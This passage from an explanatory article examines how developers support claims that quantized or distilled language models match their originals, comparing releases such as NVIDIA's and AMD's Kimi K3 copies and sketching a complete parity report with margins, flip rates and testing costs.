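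No source reported a flip rate, so Singh estimated them all from his collection of public test records. For the two pruning papers, he used rates from models quantized to 4 bits, because his data had no bit width for either. He kept this weak match and disclosed it.

The sample is also small and uneven. Five of the 16 sources are Red Hat cards, and the rule about prose excluded some claims that most readers would recognize. Singh compared six Red Hat cards with the same kind of evidence. Three stated the recovery in a sentence, two gave the copy's and the original's scores in one sentence without comment, and one gave the comparison only in a table. Keeping the two with uncommented scores was a judgement call. The audit therefore can't show how common such gaps are among developers in general.

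### Nine releases compared

Several releases since the ones Singh audited follow the same patterns. Three of those in the table are further quantized copies of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already published in 4 bits. The three are NVIDIA's copy (2026), the one described in AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*, and the VESSL copy.

| Release | Claim or wording | Compared with | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
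| Red Hat, models in NVFP4 | "near-baseline accuracy at large scale" | BF16 originals | Two leaderboards and HumanEval, with some tests shown separately |
| NVIDIA, Kimi K3 in NVFP4 | Scores side by side | K3 in 4 bits, tested by NVIDIA | Six, including long documents and tool use |
| AMD, Kimi K3 in MXFP4 with FP8 attention | 99.52% recovery | K3 in 4 bits | GSM8K |
| VESSL, Kimi K3 in INT4 | Differences within error ranges | Published K3 scores | Four, including long documents |
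| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 Thinking | "lossless 2x speed-up" | Rival models and an earlier Kimi model | 21 |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | No claim of parity with a higher-precision version | Rival models | 45 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Evaluations run in MXFP4 | No published 16-bit original | OpenAI's own evaluations |
| DeepSeek, students of R1 | 1.5B student beats GPT-4o in mathematics | Mainly models that don't reason at length | Reasoning tests |
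| Alibaba, small Qwen3 models | Lead over open models of similar or larger size | Rival models, with teachers' scores in the same report | Reasoning, coding, instructions and open-ended prompts |

Of the comparisons for quantized copies, only VESSL's includes error ranges. NVIDIA and Red Hat don't give the number of runs or include item-level results with their comparisons. NVIDIA's and AMD's tests don't cover refusals or languages other than English. NVIDIA warns that the model may give toxic replies to toxic prompts but doesn't compare how often the copy and the original do so.

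Red Hat's FP8 copy of Llama-3.1-8B and the AMD copy of K3 both have a recovery of 99.52%. The Red Hat figure comes from tens of thousands of questions on several subjects. The AMD figure comes from the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, on which K3 scored 96.82% and the copy 96.36%, a difference of six problems.

Though small, that test supports parity within a 2-point margin. The original got 42 problems wrong and the copy 48, so at most 90 answers can have flipped between right and wrong. Even if all 90 did, the 90% interval would run from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.7. Readers can sometimes limit the flip rate this way when both scores are close to 100%. But these are school mathematics problems with short solutions, and K3 is mainly used for long coding sessions and research tasks, where a loss from quantization would matter more.

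### Running the original again

NVIDIA tested both the original K3 and its own copy, while VESSL relied on published scores for the original. The next table shows why the difference matters.

| Test | K3, published by Moonshot AI | K3, tested by NVIDIA | Copy, tested by NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 93.5 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
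| MMMU-Pro (images) | 81.6 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | not listed | 80.6 | 79.8 |

In the NVIDIA tests, the copy and the original were never more than 0.8 points apart, and the copy scored higher on three of the six tests. Compared with the published scores, the copy would seem to have lost 6.5 points on MMMU-Pro and 8.1 on Terminal-Bench. Those gaps come from differences in test setup, since the original scored about as far below the published scores when NVIDIA tested it. For example, Moonshot AI ran Terminal-Bench with its own agent software, and NVIDIA limited answers on the other tests to 65,536 tokens.

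The match is encouraging, but its precision is unclear. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and a score of 93.21% would mean 184.6 correct answers, so NVIDIA must have averaged several runs. But repeated runs add no new questions, and 198 is far below the 749 that Singh recommends for GPQA.

As with the VESSL copy, the comparison covers only the second rounding, here from one 4-bit format to another, along with the change from 16-bit to 8-bit weights in parts of the attention layers. K3 can read about a million tokens, but NVIDIA validated its setup with a limit of 196,608, so performance on longer inputs is unknown.

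### Recovery averages and perplexity

Developers can average the recoveries from each test or calculate recovery from the average scores, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose a copy scores 80 on an easy test, the same as its original, and 9 on a hard test, where the original scored 10. The recoveries are 100% and 90%, which average 95%. The average score, however, falls only from 45 to 44.5, a recovery of 98.9%. Both figures are correct, but a developer that reports only one should state which method it used and give the separate scores.

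Red Hat shows separate scores for its NVFP4 models only in charts, so readers have to estimate the actual losses from the height of the bars. It describes the MMLU scores as typically within 3–4% of the originals', which would allow a loss of about 3 points for a model that scores 80.

Red Hat also doesn't give the accuracy targets that its released models had to meet. Publishing them would have come close to declaring a margin. If readers knew that the target for an 8B model was 95% recovery, for instance, they could decide whether a 5% loss was acceptable.

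Some claims rest on perplexity alone. Singh's audit provides little information about these, because he included them only if the source also made a claim about benchmark accuracy. Perplexity is useful for comparing quantization methods because it takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to small changes. But like any average, it can hide large losses on particular inputs, which weakens it as evidence of parity.

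A relative improvement in perplexity is even weaker evidence of parity. Suppose plain rounding raises a model's perplexity from 10.0 to 11.0 and a better method raises it to 10.5. The developer can truthfully report that its method halves the increase, which is a good reason to prefer that method. But perplexity is still higher than the original's, and the reported figure doesn't show how the remaining increase affects the model's answers.

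### Scores at low precision and comparisons with rivals

On the model card for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI calls a doubling of speed and reductions in latency and memory use "lossless". It never directly claims that the model scores the same as a higher-precision version, but many readers will probably infer this, since a speed-up is only lossless if quality stays the same. Its launch post describes the same INT4 training without using the word "lossless".

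To reduce noise in the K2 Thinking tests, Moonshot AI averaged 32 runs on two mathematics competitions, 16 when the model could use Python, and five on coding tasks. Averaging makes the INT4 scores more reliable, but it doesn't show how INT4 affected them.

Comparisons with rivals are also difficult because the rivals' scores often come from elsewhere. For K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI took some rivals' scores from other companies' announcements and public rankings, and ran other tests itself. Differences in test setup can change scores considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, K2 Thinking scored 44.9 using search tools with the Hugging Face website blocked. It scored 51.3 when it could access the site, possibly because it could find test answers there. For K3, Moonshot AI took several of its own model's scores from outside evaluators. Those scores are more independent,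 but they still don't provide a higher-precision baseline.

Developers of distilled models also compare them with rivals, but a lead over a rival doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability a student kept. DeepSeek and Alibaba published their teachers' scores as well, so readers can calculate what share of the teacher's score each student retained, but not how often student and teacher agree.

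### Copies that other companies host

Many people use a model through a hosting company other than its developer. The developer's evidence may not apply to that service, because the host may have quantized the model further or be running it with different software.

Small differences in software can greatly affect a model's results. NVIDIA's copy of K3 comes with a patch for vLLM that, among other changes, corrects a scale in the NVFP4 calculation. Users need the patch until a released version of vLLM includes these changes. Moonshot AI warns that the output of K3 itself may become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software leaves out any of the model's earlier reasoning in a conversation. It also says that K2 Thinking may not reproduce its published scores on kimi.com, the company's own chat service, because the service uses fewer tools and steps than the tests did.

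In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed using statistical tests to check which model a hosted service is running. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy, then checks whether both sets could plausibly come from the same model. If the trusted copy answers a question with "apple" 60% of the time and the service does so 40% of the time, then with 100 answers from each, the gap is nearly three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. If the service's rate were 55%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,500 answers from each. Using many prompts gives a test more chances to find a large difference.

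A test like this can show that a service differs from the trusted copy, but not that it is worse. It also requires a trusted copy, which outsiders can run only if the weights are public. The model's developer is in a better position because it knows the intended settings. Moonshot AI has checked outside providers of its models. Before it released K3's weights, it also worked with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to align technical details.

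### An example of a complete parity report

Singh proposes that every claim of parity include a margin, a paired test at that margin, the flip rate next to the change in score, the number of questions used and needed, and the item-level results. In his example, GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored nearly the same on 1,000 GSM8K problems, averaging 74.3% and 73.7%. An ordinary report would stop at those scores. Singh's would also report that 17.7% of the answers flipped between the two copies and that a test for parity within 2 points would need 2,730 problems.

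These five items leave out much of what can go wrong after quantization, so a complete report should also cover long inputs, other languages and refusals. The following example is for an invented chat model with 8 billion weights.

- **Models:** the BF16 original and one 4-bit copy (W4A16, made with GPTQ), with the exact files and the calibration set.
- **Setup:** the same software, prompts, scoring rules and token limits for both models. The developer ran the original twice, and 1.5% of its answers flipped between runs.
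- **Margins, set before testing:** 1 point for general questions and for both tests of refusals, and 2 points for the rest.

| Area | Questions | Losses | Gains | Flip rate | Change in points | 90% interval | Within margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, English | 12,000 | 520 | 484 | 8.4% | −0.3 | −0.7 to +0.1 | Yes |
| Mathematics, long answers | 3,000 | 210 | 165 | 12.5% | −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | Not shown |
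| Inputs of 100,000 tokens | 3,000 | 151 | 127 | 9.3% | −0.8 | −1.7 to +0.1 | Yes |
| General questions, Swahili | 3,000 | 236 | 224 | 15.3% | −0.4 | −1.6 to +0.8 | Yes |
| Harmful requests refused | 3,000 | 30 | 24 | 1.8% | −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 | Yes |
| Harmless requests answered | 3,000 | 25 | 28 | 1.8% | +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.5 | Yes |

- **Result:** "The copy matched the original within our margins in five of six areas. In mathematics it scored 1.5 points lower, and we have not shown parity."
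- **Files:** every prompt, answer and score for all three runs.

The developer could not call this copy "lossless", but users would have good reason to choose it for Swahili customer service and would know to look for another copy for mathematics. The margin allowed for refusals is smaller because failures to refuse are rare. If the original answered 2% of harmful requests, a 2-point drop in the refusal rate would double the number of harmful replies.

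The cost depends mostly on the length of the texts. The next table covers three runs, two of the original and one of the copy. It uses Moonshot AI's prices for the much larger K3, which are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Area | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question | Cost of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, English | 500 | 1,000 | $594 |
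| Mathematics | 200 | 10,000 | $1,355 |
| Long inputs | 100,000 | 200 | $2,727 |
| General questions, Swahili | 500 | 1,000 | $149 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 100 | 500 | $140 |
| Total | | | about $4,965 |

An 8B model on the developer's own processors would cost far less to test. Long inputs make up more than half of the total cost. The developer could save most of that by asking ten questions about each document, because Moonshot AI charges only $0.30 per million tokens for input that its servers have already stored. This would reduce the cost of the long-input tests to about $540. But questions about the same document are not fully independent, so the interval would have to be wider.

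These figures leave out staff time, which may well cost more than the computing. Someone has to check the scoring rules, read a sample of the replies to harmful requests, and find or write 3,000 good questions in Swahili. The developer has to do most of this work only once, because it can reuse the questions for its next copy.
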